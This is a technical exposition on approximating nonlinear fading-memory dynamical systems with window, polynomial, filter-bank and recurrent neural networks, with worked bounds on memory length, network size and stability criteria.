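Adjusting γ helps little. With γ = 0.9, the window shrinks to m = 44, but the network's share of the tolerance falls to 0.001 and the depth rises to about 10^138. With γ = 0.1, the window grows to m = 65 and the depth is about 10^137. The best choice, a little above 1/2, still gives a depth of about 10^118.

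Yet a single linear layer with 51 weights approximates this system to within 0.005. It multiplies the input at lag s by 0.1 × 0.9^s for s = 0, …, 50 and adds up the results. It can be written as a ReLU network with two hidden units, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If the network adds no error, the windowing error can be as large as the full tolerance of 0.01, and 44 weights are enough.

### Why the bound is so large

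The theorem shows that a network of the stated size is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work. The formula uses only the system's memory length, its modulus of continuity and the range of its inputs, so it doesn't account for the leaky average being linear. The same bound must cover every other system with the same memory length and modulus of continuity, including some extremely complicated ones.

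The counting argument shows how complicated functionals of a signal can be. It uses systems whose output depends only on the last 51 inputs and never changes by more than the largest change in any of those inputs. The 100 points ±0.0101, ±0.0303, …, ±0.9999 on each of the 51 axes form a grid of 100^51 = 10^102 points in the cube. Each grid point can be assigned the value 0.0101 or −0.0101, in any pattern. Neighbouring grid points are 0.0202 apart, so every pattern extends to a system of this kind whose output is zero for zero input. Any two different patterns differ by 0.0202 at some grid point, so a network family that approximates all these systems to within 0.01 must have enough parameters to store 10^102 bits.

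For these systems windowing causes no error, so γ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the theorem gives a depth of about 10^104, ignoring constants. The bound is large mainly because the theorem covers a large class of systems. Even a tighter proof could not reduce it to a practical size without assuming more about the system.

The formula ignores the fact that old inputs usually matter less than recent ones. The modulus ω_m allows all 51 inputs to change by the same amount, even though in the leaky average the current input has about 190 times the weight of one from 50 steps ago. *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) accounts for this by considering systems with Lipschitz fading memory, where the change in output is at most proportional to the discounted difference between the inputs. The metric entropy of a class is roughly the number of bits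 needed to specify any member to within a given tolerance. The paper proves that recurrent networks built from ReLU networks are optimal by this standard for a wide range of such systems.

### Polynomials instead of networks

Nothing in the combined proof depends on f being a neural network. Boyd and Chua had used polynomials in 1985. A finite Volterra series is a map of the form

(Gu)(t) = h₀ + ∫h₁(τ)u(t−τ) dτ + ∬h₂(τ₁, τ₂)u(t−τ₁)u(t−τ₂) dτ₁dτ₂ + …,

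with finitely many terms and with fixed, integrable functions hₙ called kernels. Boyd and Chua proved that every time-invariant map with fading memory has a finite Volterra series within ε of it, at all times and for all inputs with a given bound on size and slope.

Their proof starts from linear functionals Gu = ∫g(τ)u(−τ) dτ for which ∫|g(τ)|/w(τ) dτ is finite, which makes G continuous in the weighted norm. For any two different pasts u and v, choosing g(τ) = (u(−τ) − v(−τ))w(τ)e^(−τ) gives different values Gu and Gv, because Gu − Gv is the integral of a quantity that is never negative and is positive somewhere. By the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial in finitely many of these functionals is therefore within ε of F₀ on the compact, shift-closed set of pasts. Multiplying out the polynomial gives the Volterra kernels.

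In discrete time the linear functionals can be plain delays, which gives what Boyd and Chua call a nonlinear moving average:

y(t) = p(u(t), u(t−1), …, u(t−M+1)), where p is a polynomial.

This window approximator uses a polynomial instead of a network. The theorem requires only that the inputs are bounded and the map has fading memory, which in this setting is the same as Sandberg's assumption.

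Polynomials are inefficient when the system has a sharp corner. Hanson and Raginsky give an example that they admit is contrived, a linear filter followed by a ReLU. With the leaky average as the filter, the system is

y(t) = ReLU(0.1 Σ 0.9^s u(t−s)).

A window network with 44 weights and a single ReLU approximates the system to within 0.01. To see what degree a polynomial approximator needs, consider constant inputs c between −1 and 1. The true output approaches ReLU(c), while a Volterra series of order n gives a polynomial in c of degree at most n. The best polynomial of degree n has a maximum error of about 0.14/n on this interval, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires degree 14 and a tolerance of 0.001 requires about 140. The required degree grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance.

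The number of coefficients can be far greater than the degree. One way to reach an error of 0.01 is to use a window of 51 inputs and a polynomial of degree 28 in their weighted sum, which is the single number that the filter produces. This polynomial has at most 29 coefficients when written in terms of the weighted sum, but more than 10^21 when multiplied out in terms of the 51 inputs.

ReLU networks approximate polynomials much more efficiently than polynomials approximate ReLUs. Hanson and Raginsky note that if a polynomial of degree d replaces the ReLU in the example, a network of depth O(d + log(d/ε)) with O(d log(d/ε)) units is enough. The network's size grows only logarithmically in 1/ε because depth lets it fold an interval repeatedly. Each fold doubles the number of straight pieces in its approximation to x², which cuts the error to a quarter.

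Boyd and Chua's example, a detector, has a similar corner. It passes the input through a low-pass filter, squares the result, smooths it with a slower filter and takes the square root. For a constant input c the output is |c|, which is not differentiable at zero. A Volterra series responds to constant inputs with a smooth function of c, so no Volterra series reproduces the detector exactly. But everything before the square root is a Volterra series with one kernel, so replacing the square root with a polynomial close to it on the relevant interval gives a Volterra series that approximates the detector.

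*Time-delay polynomial networks and quality of approximation* (Sandberg, 2000) gives an explicit upper bound that markedly improves Sandberg's 1998 error bounds for polynomials. These bounds apply to systems with exactly finite memory, so for a system with approximately finite memory, the total error also includes the windowing error.

### Filters instead of delays

A window stores the recent inputs one by one. One can instead pass the signal through a bank of filters and apply a memoryless function to their current outputs. Boyd and Chua proved that such a structure is general enough in continuous time. Every map in their theorem also has an approximation of the form

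dx/dt = Ax + bu, y = p(x),

where x is a finite list of filter states, A is a matrix that makes the filters forget exponentially fast, b is a vector and p is a polynomial. This works because a map with fading memory for one weighting function has it for every larger one. We can therefore choose a weighting function that falls no faster than 1/(1+s), and every exponentially decaying filter is then continuous in the weighted norm.

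Decades earlier, Norbert Wiener proposed a filter bank in which each filter weights the past by a Laguerre function, a polynomial times a decaying exponential. Boyd and Chua's proof also applies to this bank, because two pasts that give the same output from every Laguerre filter are identical. Boyd and Chua remark that Wiener and his coworkers were evidently unaware of so strong a result. The number of filters can still be large. The detector needs very many because its nonlinearity comes near the input, while the approximator's comes at the output.

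The bank has to preserve enough information about the past, which a single leaky average fails to do. An input of 0.9 now, with zeros before it, gives the output 0.09, and so does an input of 1 one step ago followed by a zero. No function of that output can distinguish the two inputs, so any approximation of even the map that outputs u(t) has an error of at least 0.45 on one of them. Stiles (1997), in *Complete Memory Structures for Approximating Nonlinear Discrete-Time Mappings*, found the exact condition in discrete time for causal, time-invariant memory stages that turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs. When followed by a sufficiently powerful memoryless stage, such a memory stage can approximate the continuous, causal, time-invariant maps with approximately finite memory if and only if it is a "complete memory". Both linear and nonlinear stages can qualify.

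These theorems do not show how to find the approximator. Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for doing so from input and output measurements alone. *On approximation structures for nonlinear systems*, a later University of Texas dissertation, addressed part of the problem. It notes that earlier proofs for filters followed by a memoryless stage were not constructive in continuous time, and it proves that a constructive procedure exists.

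A well-chosen filter can save a great deal of storage. Sandberg and Xu (1997), in *Uniform approximation and gamma networks*, proved that focused gamma networks can approximate any causal, shift-invariant map with uniformly fading memory. In a gamma network, a chain of identical leaky filters replaces the delay line. The chain starts from x₀(t) = u(t), and each later stage follows

xₖ(t) = (1−μ)xₖ(t−1) + μxₖ₋₁(t−1).

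When μ = 1, every stage is a pure delay, and the network is an ordinary window network. When μ = 0.1 and the stages start from rest, the leaky average is exactly 0.1x₀(t) + 0.9x₁(t), so one stored number replaces the 43 past inputs that a window network needs to be accurate to within 0.01.

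## Which state-space systems have approximately finite memory?

Many systems come as equations instead of input-output maps. The usual form in discrete time is a state-space model,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), y(t) = g(x(t)), x(0) = ξ,

where the state x(t) is a list of n numbers. A recurrent network has this form, and here it is the system that a window network has to approximate. The resulting input-output map is causal. Hanson and Raginsky note that it is also time-invariant if f(ξ, 0) = ξ and g(ξ) = 0, because the system then rests at ξ with zero output until the first nonzero input. The leaky average has f(x, u) = 0.9x + 0.1u and g(x) = x. In this form y(t) depends on inputs only up to time t − 1, so the output comes one step later than before.

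If the effect of the initial state fades over time, we can use the state equations to derive the memory length and the modulus of continuity that the theorem for window networks requires.

### Incremental stability

Suppose two copies of a system receive the same input but start in different states. The system is incrementally stable if the two states x and x′ always satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(s) − x′(s)‖, t − s) for all s ≤ t,

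where β(C, k) is zero when C = 0, increases with the initial distance C, and falls to zero as the elapsed time k grows. The same β must work for every input in the set and every pair of states in a region that the state never leaves. For the leaky average, the common input cancels when we subtract one copy from the other, so β(C, k) = C × 0.9^k. For the running total, the distance between the copies never shrinks.

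This property is stronger than stability without an input. The system x(t+1) = (0.5 + u(t))x(t) halves its state at each step when the input is zero, but with a constant input of 1, the distance between two copies started from different states grows by half at each step. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) traces the idea to work by Trefftz and Reissig on forced oscillators. Hanson and Raginsky take their definition from this paper.

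Definitions of incremental stability vary, and Ortega and Rossmannek warn readers to check which quantities β may depend on. They give an example in which any two trajectories converge, but not at a uniform rate. The state lies on the interval from 0 to 1, with the ends joined to form a circle, and each step squares it. Every trajectory converges to 0, which is the same point as 1. But a trajectory that starts at 0.5^(1/2ⁿ), which is close to 1 for large n, reaches 0.5 after n steps, while one that starts at 0 stays there. Two trajectories can therefore be half a circle apart after any number of steps, so no single β works for all starting points. The dye tank with constant inputs also lacks a single β, because the distance is multiplied by 1 − c at each step and c can be arbitrarily close to zero.

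### Replacing the input one step at a time

Incremental stability concerns two states under the same input, whereas approximately finite memory concerns two inputs from the same starting state. Hanson and Raginsky derive approximately finite memory from incremental stability by changing the input one step at a time.

Take two inputs u and v and a time t. Start with u, replace u(0) with v(0), then replace u(1) with v(1), and continue up to time t − 1. Replacing the input at time s changes the state at time s + 1 from f(z, u(s)) to f(z, v(s)), where z is the state that v produces at time s. From then on, both versions receive the same inputs for t − s − 1 steps, so the change in the state at time t is at most

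β(‖f(z, u(s)) − f(z, v(s))‖, t − s − 1).

The total difference between the two final states is at most the sum of these terms over s = 0, …, t − 1. If v is the windowed version of u, only the steps before t − m contribute.

**Theorem (Hanson and Raginsky, 2019).** Suppose that changing the input by δ changes f by at most L_f δ, and that changing the state by δ changes g by at most L_g δ. For inputs between −R and R, suppose that the state stays in a compact set of diameter D and that the system is incrementally stable, with β(C, 0) + β(C, 1) + β(C, 2) + … finite for every C. Then the input-output map has approximately finite memory and is continuous, with

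m*(ε) ≤ the smallest m for which β(D, m) + β(D, m+1) + … < ε/L_g,

ω_t(δ) ≤ L_g [β(L_f δ, 0) + … + β(L_f δ, t−1)].

The published statement starts the first sum at m + 1, but the proof gives m.

For the leaky average with inputs between −1 and 1, L_f = 0.1, L_g = 1 and D = 2. The first sum is 20 × 0.9^m, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a window of m = 73. The true memory length is 44, one more than before because of the delay. The bound is too large because it uses the full diameter, 2, as the limit on how far each missing input can move the state, when the actual limit is L_f R = 0.1. Replacing D with 0.1 reduces the sum to 0.9^m and gives a window of 44, which matches the true memory length. The bound on the modulus of continuity, ω_t(δ) ≤ δ, is also the best possible.

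### Does the sum have to be finite?

The proof adds up the effects of all inputs before the window, and there can be arbitrarily many of them. For example, if β(C, k) = C/k^α for k ≥ 1, the sum is finite only when α > 1. When α = 1, an input's effect still tends to zero as the input gets older, but the bound on the total effect is infinite for every window length.

Approximately finite memory does not require this condition. The old inputs affect the output at time t only through the state at time t − m. The states for the original and windowed inputs both lie in the compact set at that time, so they are at most D apart. Both then evolve under the same inputs for m steps, so the outputs at time t differ by at most L_g β(D, m). This bound goes to zero as m grows, even if the sum is infinite. Each F_t is also continuous, because it combines finitely many continuous functions. Approximately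 finite memory and continuity are enough for the theorem on window networks to apply.

For example, consider

x(t+1) = x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|) + u(t), y(t) = x(t),

with inputs between −1 and 1 and a start at zero. The state stays between −1.62 and 1.62. A distance of C between two copies shrinks to at most C/(1 + C/2) in one step, so we can take β(C, k) = C/(1 + Ck/2). No summable β exists, because with zero input the distance between a copy at C and a copy at 0 is exactly C/(1 + Ck) after k steps. The theorem above therefore does not apply. The direct comparison with the zero state still shows that a window of 199 steps gives an error below 0.01, and at least 100 steps are necessary.

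A finite sum does give an explicit bound on the modulus of continuity at all times, which helps estimate the network's size. In this example, the output can be much more sensitive to the input than the update rule suggests. Changing a constant input from 0 to 0.0001 eventually moves the state by about 0.01.

Ortega and Rossmannek prove a general result that also has no condition on the rate of decay. If the inputs and states form compact sets and each infinite input history is compatible with exactly one state history, then the system has fading memory, and the effect of its starting state fades at a rate that is uniform over all states and inputs.

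### Contraction

The simplest test looks at a single step. A system is a contraction if, for some λ < 1,

‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

for all states x and x′ and all inputs u in the range. Repeating the step gives β(C, k) = Cλ^k.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, used this condition to compare a recurrent network with a truncated version that restarts from the zero state k steps before each output. They assume that f(0, 0) = 0 and that the full network also starts at zero. Its state then never exceeds L_f R/(1 − λ) in size, because each input adds at most L_f R and each step shrinks what is already there. The two versions are at most this far apart when the truncated one restarts, and k steps later they are at most λ^k times as far apart. The outputs therefore agree to within ε if

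k ≥ log(L_f L_g R / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

For the leaky average and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives the correct value of 44. The argument is again the direct comparison, so it involves no sum.

An ordinary recurrent network with the update x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t) + Uu(t)) passes the test if ‖W‖ < 1, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so it cannot increase the distance between two states.

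Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) need stricter conditions. An LSTM stores information in a memory cell, and a forget gate multiplies the cell's contents at each step by factors between 0 and 1. Miller and Hardt's conditions limit the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the recurrent matrices. If the forget factors never exceed 0.9, the limit is 0.1 for the input and output gates, 0.025 for the new cell contents and 0.01 for the forget gate itself. These conditions guarantee a contraction over a block of steps whose length grows with the logarithm of the state's dimension. Miller and Hardt call the conditions fairly restrictive and leave open whether a single step is a contraction in the ordinary distance.

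Miller and Hardt also compare the full and truncated networks when both are trained from the same initial weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Truncation changes each gradient by an amount proportional to kλ^k, and these small differences could build up over many adjustments. They prove that this does not happen for smooth contracting networks when the step size at the i-th adjustment is proportional to 1/i. After N adjustments, the two trained networks have outputs within ε of each other if k is at least of order log(N/ε), with the other constants fixed. They also found examples where this bound fails when the step sizes shrink more slowly, as they do in most practical training.

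### The Demidovich criterion

A system can forget its starting state without being a contraction in the ordinary distance. Take

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t).

If two copies start with a difference of (0, 1), the difference becomes (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.0625). Its length more than doubles in the first step and does not fall below its starting value until the fifth. But if we measure the size of a difference (d₁, d₂) by √(d₁² + 100d₂²), each step multiplies the size of every difference by at most 0.61.

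The Demidovich criterion looks for a distance of this kind. Let J(x, u) be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. The criterion requires a symmetric positive definite matrix P and a number μ between 0 and 1 such that, for every vector v and all relevant x and u,

(Jv)ᵀP(Jv) ≤ μ vᵀPv.

In words, the linearised system shrinks every small difference by a factor of at most √μ when √(vᵀPv) measures its length. In the example P is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and μ is about 0.37. The set of states must be convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two states. Dividing this line into small pieces and applying the criterion to each piece shows that the whole distance shrinks by the same factor. Converting back to ordinary distance gives

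β(C, k) = √κ C μ^(k/2),

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. Contraction is the special case where P is the identity matrix and μ = λ².

If the system starts at zero and f(0, 0) = 0, Hanson and Raginsky obtain

m*(ε) ≤ 2 log(2κ L_f L_g R / ((1 − √μ)² ε)) / log(1/μ),

ω_t(δ) ≤ √κ L_f L_g δ / (1 − √μ).

In the two-state example, with y = x₁ and inputs between −1 and 1, the first formula gives a window of 24 steps for a tolerance of 0.01, while the exact window is 14 steps. Hanson and Raginsky recover Miller and Hardt's result up to constants, but the sum over inputs puts an extra factor of 2/(1 − λ) inside the logarithm. For the leaky average, this again gives 73 steps instead of 44.

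The Demidovich criterion, which uses a single matrix P, does not cover every system that forgets exponentially fast. Tran and colleagues prove that a system with a differentiable update forgets uniformly exponentially fast if and only if it is a contraction in some suitable distance, which may vary with the state and the time. More generally, a system is incrementally stable if and only if there is a function V of two states that is small exactly when they are close, large when they are far apart, and smaller after each step by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The system with update x/(1 + |x|) + u has such a function, but it fails the Demidovich criterion because the update's derivative with respect to x is 1 at x = 0.

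### Feedback loops

Finding P can be difficult, but for one common family of control systems a test on frequencies guarantees that it exists. A Lur'e system feeds its output back through a nonlinear function ψ:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bψ(u(t) − y(t)), y(t) = Cx(t).

Without ψ, the linear part amplifies a sine wave by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency, called the gain at that frequency. Hanson and Raginsky assume that ψ(0) = 0, that the linear part is stable on its own, and that its inputs can affect, and its outputs can reveal, every component of its state. They prove that the system meets the Demidovich criterion if the largest gain multiplied by the largest absolute slope of ψ is less than 1.

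The derivative matrix of this system is A − ψ′BC, which varies only through the slope ψ′. When the condition on the gain holds, the bounded-real lemma, a standard result in control theory, gives a single matrix P that works for every allowed slope. The resulting μ is larger than the square of the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, so this method never shows that the loop's memory fades faster than that of its linear part.

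The test can be much too strict because it ignores the sign of the feedback. Let the linear part be the leaky average, so x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1ψ(u(t) − x(t)). Its largest gain is 1, for a constant input, so the test allows only slopes of ψ between −1 and 1. But the derivative of x(t+1) with respect to x(t) is 0.9 − 0.1ψ′, so the slopes of ψ can lie in any closed range inside (−1, 19). We can recover this range by writing ψ(e) as 9e plus a remainder and moving 9e into the linear part. The linear part then has no memory beyond one step and a gain of 0.1, so the test allows the remainder any slopes whose magnitude stays below a bound less than 10.

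These conditions resemble the circle criterion, a classical frequency test for the stability of feedback loops. Sandberg had already proved in 1993 that feedback systems with a nonlinearity confined to a sector between two straight lines have approximately finite memory and the required continuity if they satisfy the circle criterion. In 1994 he extended this to systems whose linear part may be distributed, meaning that no finite list of numbers describes its state, as in heat flow along a rod.

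### How large is the approximating network?

Under the Demidovich criterion, the memory length grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and the required accuracy of the inputs is proportional to ε. Substituting both into the network-size theorem gives a ReLU window network whose width is at most a power of log(1/ε) and whose depth is at most about (c/ε)^(c log(1/ε)) for some constant c. This depth bound is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any power of 1/ε but more slowly than exp((1/ε)^a) for every a > 0.

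These numbers are still very large. For the leaky average, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the width from 52 to 74 and the depth bound from about 10^120 to about 10^244, before constants. The depth bound grows much faster for systems that forget more slowly. For the system with update x/(1 + |x|) + u, the window must grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the exponent in the depth bound also grows at that rate.

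### Hidden unstable states

Incremental stability is sufficient but not necessary for approximately finite memory. For example, adding the unstable second state x₂ described earlier to the leaky average does not change its memory length, because x₂ never affects the output. But the enlarged system is not incrementally stable, because any difference in x₂ doubles at every step. Its state also does not stay in a compact set.

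An unstable state is also harmless if it starts at zero and no input affects it. Suppose x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t), x₂ starts at zero, and the output is x₁ + x₂. The output would grow without limit if x₂ were ever nonzero, but x₂ remains zero for every input.

Boyd and Chua proved a partial converse that allows for both cases. It concerns the map from the input to the whole state of a continuous-time system that starts at zero. Suppose this map has fading memory on a set of inputs, and following one input from the set with another gives an input in the set. Then any two trajectories that start from reachable states and receive the same input converge to each other. A state is reachable if some input in the set can produce it from the zero state.

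To see why, suppose two inputs produce two reachable states by time T, and the same signal then follows both. The combined inputs differ only before T, and this difference recedes into the past, so fading memory makes the states converge. Chua and Green had called this property a unique steady state, and Ortega and Rossmannek show that it is the same as input forgetting.

The theorem does not apply when the unstable component x₂ receives inputs but does not affect the output, because the map from input to state lacks fading memory. If no input reaches x₂, the theorem applies, but only to states with x₂ = 0.

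Boyd and Chua also give a local test for continuous-time systems. If the equations are continuously differentiable near an equilibrium, and the linearised system there is exponentially stable and controllable, the map from input to state has fading memory for sufficiently small inputs.

### Fading memory in state-space form

The definitions so far treat the starting state and the inputs separately. Bainier and colleagues combine them in a single inequality for continuous-time systems. A system has state-space fading memory if, for any two starting states and any two inputs u and v, the outputs y and y′ satisfy

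‖y(t) − y′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + γ(sup w(t−s)‖u(s) − v(s)‖),

where the supremum is over times s from 0 to t. The function γ is increasing with γ(0) = 0, and the memory kernel w falls to zero as the elapsed time grows. For the low-pass filter τ dy/dt = −y + u, one can take β(C, t) = Ce^(−t/τ), γ(r) = 2r and w(s) = e^(−s/2τ).

Like the earlier definition of fading memory, this inequality gives a window length directly. For inputs between −R and R, restricting the input to a window of length η changes the output by at most γ(w(η)R). For the low-pass filter with R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this bound gives a window of 10.6τ, while the window actually needed is 4.6τ.

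If we remove the kernel w and take the output to be the whole state, the inequality defines incremental input-to-state stability, a standard property in control theory. This property guarantees that small differences between inputs cause small differences between states, but it does not give older input differences less weight. Bainier and colleagues prove that older differences do get less weight in a time-invariant system if the property holds for all starting states, the inputs have a common bound, and the starting states of interest form a compact set.

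Their proof uses a function V that measures the distance between two trajectories. They rescale it so that

dV/dt ≤ −λV + μ(‖u − v‖)

for some λ > 0 and some increasing function μ with μ(0) = 0. The bounds on the inputs and starting states keep everything in a compact set, which guarantees that a finite μ exists. Solving the inequality gives an integral in which a difference from time s has weight e^(−λ(t−s)). Half of this exponential decay keeps the integral finite, and the other half becomes the discount on old inputs. The resulting kernel is explicit but conservative.

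If the inputs also have limited slope, Boyd and Chua's theorem applies, so a bank of linear filters followed by a memoryless function can approximate the output for all time. Bainier and colleagues apply their result to memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. When the current is bounded and continuous, the voltage has fading memory if the internal state is incrementally input-to-state stable and the resistance changes at most in proportion to the state.

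They also give three examples that show why the assumptions matter. In one, an input delay grows without limit:

dx/dt = −x + ∫u(s) ds, with the integral from 0 to min(1, t).

Small differences in the input cause small differences in the state, but the input during the first unit of time has a permanent effect. If two inputs differ by 1 during that time and agree afterwards, the difference between the states tends to 1.

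Another example has no delay but varies with time:

dx/dt = (−x + u)/(t + 1).

Its solution is x(t) = (x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ u(s) ds)/(t + 1), so when x(0) = 0 and t is large, x(t) is nearly the average of all inputs so far. The effect of each input shrinks over time, but old and new inputs always have equal weight. Bainier and colleagues use arbitrarily large inputs to show that no kernel works, but bounded inputs are enough. If two systems start in the same state, and one input exceeds the other by 1 until time t/2 and equals it from then on, the states at time t differ by (t/2)/(t + 1). This difference approaches 1/2 as t grows, even though the inputs have agreed for longer and longer.

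The remaining example is time-invariant, but a second state variable acts as a clock:

dx₁/dt = −x₁², dx₂/dt = x₁(−x₂ + u).

If x₁ starts at 1, then x₁(t) = 1/(t + 1), and x₂ behaves like the average above. The system is incrementally input-to-state stable for these starting states but not for all of them, because x₂ never changes when x₁ starts at zero. It is still an open question whether time-invariant systems without delays that are incrementally input-to-state stable for all starting states always have fading memory, without bounds on the inputs or starting states. Bainier and colleagues found no counterexample.

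## When can a recurrent network serve as the approximator?

Unlike a window network, a recurrent network computes each state from its own previous state, so an error at one step carries into the next. The classical theorem guarantees only that a single step is accurate. Whether the errors stay small over many steps depends mainly on whether small disturbances to the target system shrink or grow over time.

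### Errors that feed back

Suppose the target has the update x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and one step multiplies the distance between two states under the same input by at most λ. Let the network's update f̂ differ from f by at most η at every state and input that the network meets. If x and x̂ are the two states, then

|x̂(t+1) − x(t+1)| ≤ |f̂(x̂(t), u(t)) − f(x̂(t), u(t))| + |f(x̂(t), u(t)) − f(x(t), u(t))| ≤ η + λ|x̂(t) − x(t)|.

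If both start in the same state, the error after t steps is therefore at most η(1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1)).

| λ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10η | 10η | 10η |
| 0.99 | 63η | 100η | 100η |
| 1 | 100η | 1,000η | no bound |
| 1.1 | 138,000η | 2.5 × 10⁴² η | no bound |

These bounds are exact for f(x, u) = λx + u when the network adds an error of η at every step. For λ < 1 the total error never exceeds η/(1−λ), so to guarantee the same limit on it, each step must be ten times as accurate when λ = 0.99 as when λ = 0.9.

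Only the target has to contract, because the inequality uses nothing about f̂ except its closeness to f. However, the network must be accurate at the states it itself reaches, which may lie slightly outside the target's range. It is enough for f̂ to be within η of f at all states within η/(1−λ) of that range. By the inequality, the network's state then stays inside this region at every step.

### Storing the window in the state

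One kind of recurrent network avoids the problem. If inputs lie between −R and R, a recurrent network with m + N ReLUs can reproduce any window network with context length m and one hidden layer of N ReLUs, except that the output arrives one step later. One unit stores u(t) + R, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Each of the next m − 1 units copies the unit before it. The other N units compute the hidden layer from the current input and the stored ones, and the readout adds up their outputs.

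This chain has no loops, so an error disappears after at most m steps. Recurrent networks can therefore approximate every map that window networks can, and the approximation holds for all time. Units with a smooth activation copy values imperfectly, but scaling down the stored values keeps the loss small. For example, the leaky average needs 43 copies for an accuracy of 0.01. If tanh units store 0.01u instead of u, these copies together lose at most about 0.14% of the value.

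The disadvantage is the network's size, because it has to store the whole window and approximate a function of all m + 1 inputs in it. The enormous size bounds for window networks therefore apply to it too. Approximating the update f could take a much smaller network, since f has only n + 1 variables when the state has n components, however long the memory is.

A feedforward approximation of f easily becomes a standard recurrent network. Suppose f̂(x, u) = Cσ(Ax + Bu + θ), where σ acts on each component separately. Taking the hidden layer z as the new state gives

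z(t+1) = σ(ACz(t) + Bu(t) + θ), x̂(t) = Cz(t).

The recurrent network has as many units as the hidden layer, and it follows f̂ exactly if it starts with Cz(0) = x(0).

### Finite-time theorems

Funahashi and Nakamura used a similar change of variables in continuous time for their theorem on trajectories without inputs. Their recurrent units also decay on their own, which adds a term −x/τ to the rate of change. A large enough time constant τ makes this term as small as needed on a compact set.

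The proof then needs a bound on how far two trajectories drift apart. If the rates of change differ by at most η, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the target's rate (the rate changes by at most L times any change in the state), then the distance after time t is at most

(η/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. With L = 1, an accuracy of 0.01 requires η to be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ up to time 10 and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ up to time 20. For any fixed T, the classical theorem guarantees that a network this accurate exists. Hanson points out that the later finite-time theorems for systems with inputs rely on the same inequality. In *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees*, Ságodi and Park (2026) call such bounds vacuous for long-term behaviour.

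Like the error bound in *DeepONet*, this one has to allow for systems that amplify old errors. The constant L is the same for dx/dt = x, where errors can grow as fast as the inequality allows, and dx/dt = −x, where they never exceed η.

### Simulation for all time

In *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets* (2020), Hanson and Raginsky removed the time limit for incrementally stable systems. They consider systems dx/dt = f(x, u), y = Hx with bounded inputs, where f is continuously differentiable and H is a matrix. As before, β(C, t) bounds the distance after time t between two trajectories that start a distance C apart and receive the same input.

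**Simulation theorem.** Suppose that the starting states form a compact set, that the state from each start remains in a compact set for all inputs, and that the system is incrementally stable with a β for which

b = ∫₀^∞ β′(0, t) dt is finite,

where β′(0, t) is the derivative of β with respect to C at C = 0. Then for every ε > 0 there is a recurrent network

dz/dt = −z/τ + σ(Az + Bu)

whose linear readouts stay within ε of x(t) and y(t) for all t ≥ 0, all these starting states and all inputs, if the network starts in a state matched to x(0).

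The quantity β′(0, t) bounds how much of a tiny disturbance remains after time t. If the network's rate of change is wrong by at most δ, its error during a short interval dr around time r acts as a disturbance of size at most δ dr. This disturbance contributes at most δβ′(0, t−r) dr to the error at time t. The contributions add up to at most bδ, so b corresponds to 1/(1−λ) in discrete time. If bδ is smaller than the margin around the target's states on which the approximation is accurate, the network's state never leaves the margin, and this bound holds for all time.

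For the low-pass filter τ dy/dt = −y + u, b equals the filter's time constant τ. More generally, b = c/κ both for exponential decay, β(C, t) = cCe^(−κt), and for power-law decay, β(C, t) = cC/(1+t)^(1+κ), so forgetting need not be exponential.

A finite b is sufficient for all-time approximation but not necessary. For example, in the system dx/dt = −x|x| + u with zero input, states that start at C and 0 are C/(1 + Ct) apart after time t. This distance hardly shrinks when C is very small, so b is infinite. All-time approximation still works. If a network's rate of change is wrong by at most δ, the difference e between its state and the system's satisfies de/dt ≤ −e²/2 + δ while e is positive, so e never exceeds √(2δ) if the two start together. However, an accuracy of 0.01 requires δ = 0.00005, and halving the tolerance requires a rate four times as accurate.

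Hanson also bounds the number of units when each component of f belongs to the Barron class. A function is in this class if its Fourier transform f̃ satisfies ∫|ω||f̃(ω)| dω = C_f < ∞, which limits its high-frequency content. A feedforward network with N units can approximate such a function with an error proportional to C_f/√N. It follows that

n + 1 + 16n(C_f b‖H‖Δ)²/ε²

units are enough for the recurrent network, where n is the number of state components and Δ bounds the size of the states and inputs. Halving the tolerance multiplies the main term by four. In contrast, the bound on the depth of a window network for exponentially forgetting systems grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Much of the improvement comes from the Barron condition, which is far stronger than continuity, and C_f may itself grow quickly with the dimension.

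Slow forgetting increases b but does not always increase this bound. If every rate of change in a system becomes ten times smaller, b becomes ten times larger and C_f ten times smaller. The bound depends on how long disturbances last compared with how fast the state moves.

Unlike the window theorem, the simulation theorem covers the internal state as well as the output, so it excludes the hidden unstable states that the window theorem allows. It also guarantees nothing about the network when the network's initial state does not match the system's.

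### The echo state property

A recurrent network that starts in the wrong state may never recover, even if it approximates a system that forgets. Suppose the target is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and the approximating update is

0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x) + u.

The one-step error is at most 0.001, so the outputs always stay within 0.002 of each other. But with zero input, the approximating system has three constant states: an unstable one at 0 and stable ones at about ±0.0019. A brief pulse can therefore leave a permanent trace, though one smaller than the tolerance. A neural network can approximate this update arbitrarily closely and behave in the same way.

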